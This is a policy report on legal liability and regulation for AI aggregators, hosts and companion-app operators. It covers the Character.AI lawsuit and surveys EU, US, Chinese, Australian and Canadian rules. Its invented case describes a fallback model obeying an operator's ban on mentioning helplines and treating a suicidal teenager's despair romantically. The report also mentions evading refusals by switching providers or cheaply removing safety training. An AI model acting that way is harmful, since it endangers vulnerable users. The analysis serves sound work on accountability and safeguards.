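The best-known test of these ideas in an American court concerned Character.AI. Megan Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself following months of conversations with the company's chatbot. The founders had worked on language models at Google before starting Character.AI, and Google rehired them in 2024 as part of a deal to license the company's technology.

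Google objected that it had not created, designed or managed the app, but in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbots' output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

Conway also let the component claim against Google proceed, because Garcia alleged that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. Garcia could also pursue a claim that Google had knowingly assisted Character.AI, because she alleged that Google's staff had identified the dangers of such technology before the founders left Google.

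In January 2026, the companies and the founders agreed in principle to settle with Garcia and with families who had brought similar cases in other states. The terms were not public. Conway had ruled only that Garcia's allegations, if true, could support her claims. No jury tested them, and the settlement contained no finding that Google was liable.

The ruling is also a limited guide to wrappers. Character.AI had developed its own model, so it was both provider and operator, and Google's alleged involvement went well beyond selling API access. A provider that only sells API access to thousands of customers it has never met could argue that its position differs from Google's. That argument would be weaker if the provider had given a companion app special engineering help or knew from earlier complaints that the app was dangerous.

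### A worked case

In this invented case, a companion app called Harbour reaches its models through an aggregator. Its main model, Alder, comes from a large American provider. Its fallback, Birch, is an open-weight model run by a small hosting company.

1. Harbour tells its models to stay in character as a loving partner and never to mention helplines, because users had complained that such messages spoiled the mood.
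2. A 17-year-old signs up with a false date of birth. One evening he writes that he wants to die. Alder steps out of character and gives him a crisis line, as its provider trained it to do whatever the system prompt contains.
3. Twenty messages later, Alder's host is overloaded. The aggregator follows Harbour's fallback list and sends the conversation to Birch.
4. Birch's host accepts only shorter conversations. Under a setting that Harbour chose, the aggregator cuts the oldest messages to fit, including the boy's disclosure and Alder's reply.
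5. Birch obeys the system prompt. It stays in character and responds to his despair as a romantic gesture. He attempts suicide that night and survives with lasting injuries.

No company had all the facts in front of a person at the time, but some had much more in their systems than others.

| Party | What was in its systems | What it could have done | What it can produce afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
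| Harbour | The whole conversation, the account and its own instructions | Removed the ban on helplines, tested Birch, or stopped automatic switching after a sign of crisis | The full text, unless it has deleted it |
| Alder's provider, if it ran the model itself | The system prompt and the disclosure, but not the boy's identity or what happened next | Flagged the system prompt and warned or suspended Harbour | Perhaps 30 days of text, or none under zero retention |
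| Aggregator | Text in transit, Harbour's account and the change of model | Warned Harbour that a fallback may lack the first model's safeguards | The time of the switch and the models' names, but probably no text |
| Birch's host | The system prompt and the shortened conversation | Filtered the output | Whatever its policy lets it keep |
| Birch's developer | Nothing from that evening | Trained Birch to respond better before release | Its records of earlier safety tests |

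Harbour is the easiest to hold responsible. It wrote the instruction that made Birch dangerous, chose Birch, and chose the setting that removed the disclosure. It could have fixed all three at little cost. It may not have foreseen this exact sequence, but the operator of a companion app can easily foresee that some users will be suicidal. Harbour could still argue that the boy lied about his age, or that his own act broke the chain of causation. Courts have traditionally taken the second defence seriously in suicide cases.

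Alder's provider has a good defence because its component did what it should have. That defence would be weaker if the provider had ignored complaints about Harbour's system prompt. Like the owners of the asbestos mines, neither the provider nor Harbour can safely rely on the argument that another reckless app might have harmed the boy anyway.

The aggregator will say that it followed its customer's settings, much as a telephone company connects a call. This argument is fairly convincing if Harbour designed the fallback, but less so if the aggregator switched it on by default or advertised the two models as interchangeable. The liability of Birch's developer probably depends on whether a court considers a freely released model defective for obeying a harmful instruction.

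Suppose a jury sets the loss at $2 million and assigns 70% of the fault to Harbour, 15% to Birch's host, 10% to Alder's provider and 5% to the aggregator. Harbour owes $1.4 million but has only $100,000. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the boy receives $100,000 from Harbour and $600,000 from the others, or $700,000 in all. In a state that lets him collect the full amount from any liable defendant, he can recover the whole $2 million, and the solvent companies must cover the $1.3 million that Harbour can't pay.

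The provider's contract with Harbour would make little difference. Harbour may have promised to cover all of the provider's costs, but an indemnity from a company with $100,000 is worth at most $100,000. Whether a provider has a financial reason to examine its small customers before something goes wrong therefore depends more on the rule on shared liability than on its contracts.

The boy's lawyers would first have to prove that the character had switched models. He saw one character with one name and may not know that two models wrote its lines. Harbour's copy of the conversation would show what he read, and the aggregator's record would show when Birch took over. Alder's earlier reply, which proves that a safer response was possible, might survive only in Harbour's files, so the lawyers would need to quickly demand that every company preserve its records.

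Longer retention would make such cases easier to prove, but it would also give intruders more to steal. A name combined with several weeks of intimate conversation is more sensitive than the keys that Dragos planted. As a compromise, the operator could keep the text under strict security while the other companies record only which model answered, under which version of the system prompt, and whether a filter intervened. A court could then match the records without every company holding a copy of what the boy wrote.

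## How intermediaries could be regulated

A lawsuit against a company like Harbour begins after someone is hurt, and it depends on records that may no longer exist. A regulator can set duties in advance and check whether companies meet them. Most AI laws in force in December 2026 place duties on the company that develops a model or the company that runs an app, and mostly don't cover the aggregators and hosts in between.

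### Roles under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties by role. It uses "provider" for the maker of a finished AI system, such as an app, as well as for the developer of a model. SpringLex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* reproduces the definitions:

- A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.
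- A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for private purposes.
- An importer brings a system with a foreign company's name on it into the EU market.
- A distributor is any other company in the supply chain that makes a system available there.

The operator of a study app is therefore usually the app's provider, and a school that uses the app is a deployer. The developer of the underlying model remains the model's provider.

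A company can also take on the provider's duties by changing someone else's system. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which gives the law as amended in July 2026, lists three ways this can happen, all involving high-risk systems, such as those that mark exams or screen job applicants. The company might put its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modify one, or give an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, for example by selling a general chatbot as an exam marker.

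The original provider then has to hand over documentation, explain known failures and give the new provider access for testing. It can avoid these obligations by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. If it says this in its terms of service, a small operator could be left with all the duties and no help from the original provider.

These rules would do little about Harbour, because the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include friendship or romance. They also have little practical effect yet. The July amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

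### When changing a model makes a company its provider

The European Commission (2025) uses a different test for companies that modify a general-purpose model. Under its guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, this means the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

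Rewriting a system prompt involves no training, so it can't meet this test, and removing a model's refusals probably can't either. For a given model, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens it is trained on. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, another company would have to train it on more than 5 trillion additional tokens to meet the test. Removing the refusals with 10 million tokens would use less than a millionth of the original compute.

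The rule therefore measures effort, and removing safety training takes little. The European Commission calls the one-third figure indicative, so it could still argue that a model without refusals poses a significantly different risk. But its *General FAQ* treats the figure more like a fixed limit. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

A developer can also pass its duties on by clearly excluding its model from the EU market. If an operator then builds the model into an app and sells the app there, the Commission considers the operator the provider of the model. An operator with a long list of fallback models could take on these duties without noticing.

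### Where a pure aggregator falls

An aggregator that only forwards requests doesn't fit any of these roles well. In the Commission's example, a developer uploads a model to another company's online repository, and the developer, not the repository's owner, is the provider. The same reasoning would presumably apply to a model that customers reach through OpenRouter.

An aggregator looks more like a distributor, but the Act defines distributors as suppliers of AI systems, and a bare model offered through an API may not count as one. Even if it did, the Act's specific duties for distributors apply only to high-risk systems.

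An aggregator's own chat page is a finished product under the aggregator's name, so the aggregator is probably its provider and has to make sure users know they are talking to an AI.

Aggregators and operators can still benefit from the duties on model providers, which the Commission has been able to enforce with fines since August 2026. Providers must give information about a model's intended tasks, acceptable use and technical limits to companies that build on it. Free open-source models are exempt unless they pose a systemic risk. An operator that uses a small open-weight model as its fallback may therefore get no documentation for it, even though this is the model the operator knows least about.

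### Companion apps and frontier models in the United States

California regulates companion chatbots through the companies that offer them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines an operator as anyone who "makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state". The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims points out that this includes companies that didn't develop the chatbot. Most of the law took effect in January 2026. An operator must:

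- tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human
- publish and follow a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts
- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they are talking to an AI
- take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from showing those minors sexual images or encouraging them to engage in sexual conduct.

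People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. In California, Harbour's ban on mentioning helplines would almost certainly break this law. The switch from Alder to Birch would not be a defence, because the duty applies to the app whichever model answers. But the extra protections for minors would not have applied, because Harbour didn't know the boy was 17.

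The law doesn't cover the other companies in the chain unless they offer a companion platform themselves. How it applies to general assistants is unclear, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* predicts continuing uncertainty about which general-purpose products are covered. It's also unclear whether the law covers an aggregator's chat page where people can role-play with hundreds of models.

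California extended these rules in September 2026. The new law will limit how long minors can use chatbots, require safety plans, and require operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). OpenAI supported the bill, which had passed the state Senate 39–0 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026, *SB 1119*). New California laws normally take effect the following January.

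State laws on frontier models, the most advanced ones, apply to large developers rather than intermediaries. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

| Law | Main duties for large developers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
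| New York RAISE Act | Register, publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

An aggregator that has never trained a frontier model would presumably be outside all three, however much traffic it handles.

### China, Australia and Canada

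China regulates both model developers and the apps built on their models. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, including through an API. An app built on a model already filed with the regulator can use a simpler local registration, but must display the model's name and filing number. An operator therefore can't lawfully use an unfiled foreign model as a hidden fallback. The measures also require content to reflect "core socialist values", so registration helps the government control political speech too.

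In Australia, eSafety can legally require companies to explain how they meet the government's Basic Online Safety Expectations, as it did with the four companion apps. Companion services must also report child sexual abuse material, including newly generated images. The country's codes and standards are meant to keep children from reaching pornography or self-harm material through these services. One Australian standard specifically covers model distribution platforms, which are sites where people share models for download. This is a rare example of a rule written for an AI intermediary that doesn't run an app.

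Canada's *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) would create separate duties for chatbots that could simulate a lasting human-like relationship and are available to the public on a website or in an app. The chatbots don't have to be marketed as companions, so ChatGPT would probably be covered. An aggregator's chat page might be covered too, but a bare API would not.

DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) explains that a regulated chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation when a user expressed suicidal thoughts or an intention to seriously hurt someone, then direct the user to a crisis service with a human available at that moment. Operators would also have to reduce the risk that their chatbots pose as humans or licensed professionals, or use manipulation to encourage emotional attachment that leads to social withdrawal.

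The duty to interrupt could backfire if distressed users moved to an unregulated app that continued the conversation. Many apps may be unregulated, because the bill would automatically cover only services with more users than a threshold the government has yet to set. If the threshold were 1 million, fifty apps with 100,000 users each could serve 5 million people with the same model, and none of the apps would be covered automatically. The government could also designate a smaller service that posed a significant risk, but it would first have to know that the service existed.

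In early December 2026, a parliamentary committee was still hearing witnesses and expected to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so the bill is likely to pass in some form. DLA Piper warns that many details depend on later regulations and that full implementation could take years.

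### Identity checks

None of these laws gives aggregators and hosts a full set of duties. A law could require them to verify their customers' identities, because someone banned by a provider may now be able to reach the same model through an aggregator with a new email address. OpenAI already asks organisations for a government identity document before they can use some of its advanced models through the API.

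The closest comparison is cloud computing. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department doesn't appear to have finalized the rule.

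Its treatment of resellers is a useful example for regulating aggregators, because it would have stopped a customer from avoiding checks by buying through a middleman. But training a large model means renting many expensive chips for weeks, which gives the cloud company time and money to investigate, whereas a request for attack code may cost a few cents and finish in seconds. Verifying an app's operator also reveals nothing about the app's users.

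Checking every user would be expensive. At an invented price of $1 per check, a free app with 200,000 users would pay $200,000. The company would also hold identity documents that intruders could steal, which is a serious concern after Dragos discovered break-ins at three hosts. Schuler's *OpenMedia to CHPC* describes how OpenMedia, a Canadian digital rights group, urged the committee studying Bill C-34 to rethink the bill's age checks.

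American banks have to verify customers by collecting a name, date of birth, address and identification number before opening an account. They can then compare the name with lists of people under sanctions, but no similar list exists of people who might misuse AI. An identity check would deter some people and help the police afterwards, but it wouldn't show that a new customer was planning to break into a computer system. Identity checks are easier to justify for access to advanced hacking abilities than for homework help, since fewer people need those abilities and the possible harm is greater.

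### Passing a user identifier to the provider

A provider may see thousands of an intermediary's users as a single business customer, so it can't tell whether fifty suspicious requests came from one person or fifty. Regulators could require the intermediary to label each request with a code that always stands for the same user. OpenAI and Anthropic both have an optional field for this in their APIs.

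The code doesn't have to reveal a name. The operator can combine the user's account number with a secret key and run the result through a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to reverse. The key is important because if an operator hashed email addresses without one, a provider could hash a list of known addresses and look for matches.

Someone has to decide who can link the codes an aggregator assigns to its users. Suppose a person spreads an attack over five providers. If the aggregator generates codes with a different secret key for each provider, the person looks like five unrelated users, and only the aggregator can connect them. If it uses one key for all five, the providers could detect the pattern by comparing records, but they could also track an innocent person's medical, legal and romantic questions from one provider to another.

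Payment companies already have a similar duty. Under the American "travel rule", a bank that sends $3,000 or more for a customer must pass the customer's name, account number and certain other details to the next institution in the chain. The rule works partly because the bank has already verified the name. A chatbot app often has only an email address, so a banned user can get a new code by opening another account.

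Providers would benefit most from this duty. Its main drawback is the harm to privacy, since European data protection law generally treats such codes as personal data. Limiting their use to abuse detection and deleting them after a fixed period would reduce that harm.

### A minimum filter for every model

When an app falls back to another model, it may lose the first model's safeguards. A duty to apply a minimum filter to all the app's models would maintain protection against the most serious content. eSafety holds that operators can and should filter models they didn't develop, which supports such a duty. OpenRouter's screening for child abuse material shows that an aggregator can filter at scale.

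The difficulty grows as the filter covers more subjects. Suppose one request in 10,000 is seriously harmful, and a filter catches 90% of those but wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would block 90 harmful ones and about 5,000 harmless ones, so about 98% of the blocked requests would be harmless.

A broad filter on every host would affect security testers, among others. Cisco Talos advises security teams to keep access to a host that adds no refusals of its own, and the filter would remove that option. An aggregator also has little context, so it may not be able to tell whether a description of an overdose comes from a novelist or from a teenager in a companion app.

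These drawbacks favour a narrow filter at the aggregator, covering material that is almost never legitimate, and a more sensitive one at the operator, which knows what its app is for. Operators also need to know what standard they must meet. In *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, arcanistzed argues that Bill C-34 needs clearer criteria for deciding whether a chatbot's safeguards are adequate.

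### Disclosure of the model and host

In the invented case, the boy's lawyers had to prove that a second model had taken over. If Harbour had been required to name the model and host behind each reply, they could have shown this from the boy's screen. Disclosure would also help researchers, who otherwise can't tell which model an app uses. Steel and colleagues argue that regulation should cover the finished product, including the company's choice of model, because that determines how well users are protected.

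Operators may object that their choice of model is a trade secret, and Anthropic's constitution allows them to keep it confidential. Public labels naming the model could also help malicious users learn which one gave them what they wanted. Most users would probably ignore the labels, as they ignore other technical notices.

Requiring private records, as in the compromise suggested for Harbour's case, would avoid most of these problems. At 200 bytes each, records of a billion replies would take up 200 gigabytes, which costs about $5 a month to store at common cloud prices.

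The records would only be as reliable as the companies that wrote them, because a host that secretly substituted a cheaper model could record the wrong name. So regulators would need to check some entries with tests like the one Gao, Liang and Guestrin ran on Meta's Llama models.

### Incident reports and shared alerts

The state frontier laws require large developers to report critical safety incidents, but an operator may be the first to learn that a fallback has harmed someone, and a host may be the first to learn that intruders have copied prompts. In the EU, companies generally have to report personal data breaches within 72 hours of learning about them, whether or not they develop AI. None of the three hosts that Dragos investigated knew about its break-in, so a duty to report would have achieved little unless the hosts also had to test.

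Lawmakers would have to define "incident" carefully. If the definition were too broad, companies would protect themselves by reporting almost everything. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 fiscal year, far more than investigators could follow up individually.

Simple counts can mislead as well. From July 2027, SB 243 will require operators of companion apps to report to California how often they referred users to crisis services. A high number could mean that an app had many distressed users or that it was good at recognising them.

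Reports about individuals raise harder questions. Bill C-34 would require Canada's new regulator to issue guidelines on when a service should tell the police that a user might kill or seriously injure someone. A report could save a life, but people may stop confiding in a chatbot if they think it could report them to the police.

Companies could also alert one another, so that a person or technique blocked by one provider doesn't succeed at the next. In November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which includes a promise to share alerts about serious incidents. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) notes that the declaration sets no deadlines.

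Banks have a firmer legal basis for sharing alerts because Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects them from liability, under set conditions, when they exchange information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. Card companies go further with a shared list called MATCH. When a payment processor drops a merchant for fraud or certain other reasons, it adds the merchant to the list, usually for five years. Other processors check the list and often reject the merchants on it.

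A list of banned AI users would be more dangerous to the people on it than a list of banned merchants. A merchant's fraud leaves evidence, such as unpaid customers and disputed charges, but an AI company may ban someone because a filter wrongly flagged a novel. If every provider using the list then refused that person, one mistake would shut them out of most of the market. People on the list would need to be told they were on it and have a quick way to appeal.

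Alerts about techniques carry less of this risk. A provider could describe a new way around its filters, or give the digital fingerprint of a piece of malware, without naming anyone. Including aggregators in the sharing would help, since they may be the first to see the same technique used against several models. Such alerts would also be easier to defend under antitrust law than an agreement about which customers or requests to refuse.

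### Registration

Regulators need to know that a service exists before they can investigate it. Registration would give them the name of each operator, aggregator or host, a contact and perhaps a list of the models in use. China already registers apps built on other companies' models, while New York's register is for large frontier developers.

Canada's bill takes a lighter approach. It would let the regulator ask a chatbot service about its user numbers, to find out whether it is large enough for the law to apply. This puts little burden on small services, but the regulator can only ask services it already knows about.

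Filling in a registration form takes little effort, but waiting for approval could make a new company miss its chance in the market. Registration also doesn't by itself make an app safer. It would mainly support the other duties, by giving regulators someone to ask for records and providers a way to check who their customers are. Anonymous services abroad would be the least likely to register, though providers and hosts could refuse to supply them.

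### One legal minimum for all providers

The rival approach is to set the same minimum for every model, so that a user who switches providers faces the same restriction. Steel and colleagues argue that the market won't produce such a minimum. A company notices when its chatbot refuses too much, because users leave, but it rarely loses a customer when the chatbot harms someone, and often nobody else finds out.

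The EU has set a minimum standard in one area by banning AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. A company can't defend such an app by pointing out that similar ones exist.

In the United States, three proposals before Congress would deal with the most dangerous models. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). They differ in how firm a minimum they would set:

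| Proposal | How it would work |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Places government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties |

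None of these bills was law in early December, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. The MONITOR Act comes closest to solving the switching problem, because the government could refuse to approve a model with weak safeguards before users refused by other models switched to it. The FRONTIER Act would let the government block the most dangerous models but otherwise leave providers free to set different rules.

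A determined user needs only one model that won't refuse the request, so a legal minimum safety standard stops that user only if it covers nearly every capable model. Open-weight models from abroad may be the hardest to cover, because their developers may have no staff or property in the country that passed the law.

Lawmakers could prohibit hosts and aggregators from offering models that fail a minimum safety standard. This would remove those models from the menus where most people would find them. A minimum standard for providers may therefore need some regulation of intermediaries to work.

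Even with a minimum safety standard for models, intermediaries would need their own rules, because the standard can't cover every use. A model could pass all the government's tests on weapons and still follow an intermediary's instruction never to mention helplines. But a minimum standard would be simpler to enforce than separate duties for thousands of apps, since there are far fewer developers of advanced models.

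### Objections to regulating intermediaries

Compliance costs would burden small firms most. If complying cost $150,000 a year, that would be 15% of revenue for a company earning $1 million and 0.015% for one earning $1 billion. Penalties can also be disproportionate. Under Bill C-34, the maximum administrative penalty would be the greater of C$10 million and 3% of worldwide revenue, so a company earning C$2 million could in theory face a penalty of five times its revenue, though the regulator would have to consider its ability to pay.

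Exempting small firms would solve this problem but would also exempt some of the riskiest services, such as the companion app Nomi, which had no safety staff. Lawmakers could instead base the duties on risk. A small companion app would then have to respond properly to suicidal users, while a small app that summarises invoices would have almost no duties.

A small operator can choose another model, change its system prompt or filter the output. It can't retrain a model it doesn't own, which is a good reason not to blame it for every bad answer. Providers could help by testing their models with instructions that companion apps commonly use and publishing the results.

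Privacy advocates have a strong case against requiring intermediaries to read or keep more text. A zero-retention customer might be a lawyer discussing a client or a doctor asking about a patient. If the law forced aggregators to keep every prompt in case someone was planning an attack, an intruder could find all of those prompts in one place. The objection is much weaker against registration, incident reports and records of which model answered, because none of these requires a copy of the conversation.

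Regulation could also increase concentration among aggregators. OpenRouter, which Stripe owns, could afford lawyers and round-the-clock monitoring, but a small gateway might have to close. Fewer companies would then handle more of the world's prompts, so a single break-in or bad decision would affect more people. A common minimum for providers carries a related risk, because smaller models could lose the requests they get by being more lenient. Free compliance tools and duties that increase with traffic would help small aggregators, but larger ones would still have an advantage.

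The last objection is that people can download a model and run it without any intermediary, so identity checks and aggregator filters wouldn't reach them. Defenders of regulation can reply that most people won't go to that trouble, especially for large models that need expensive hardware. People who rent the hardware still deal with a cloud company. A law can also cover the sharing sites where people usually download models, as Australia's standard does.

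But a site can't recall copies people already have, and people can share those copies privately. Rules for intermediaries would therefore protect users of companion apps much better than they would stop an organised group with its own computers.
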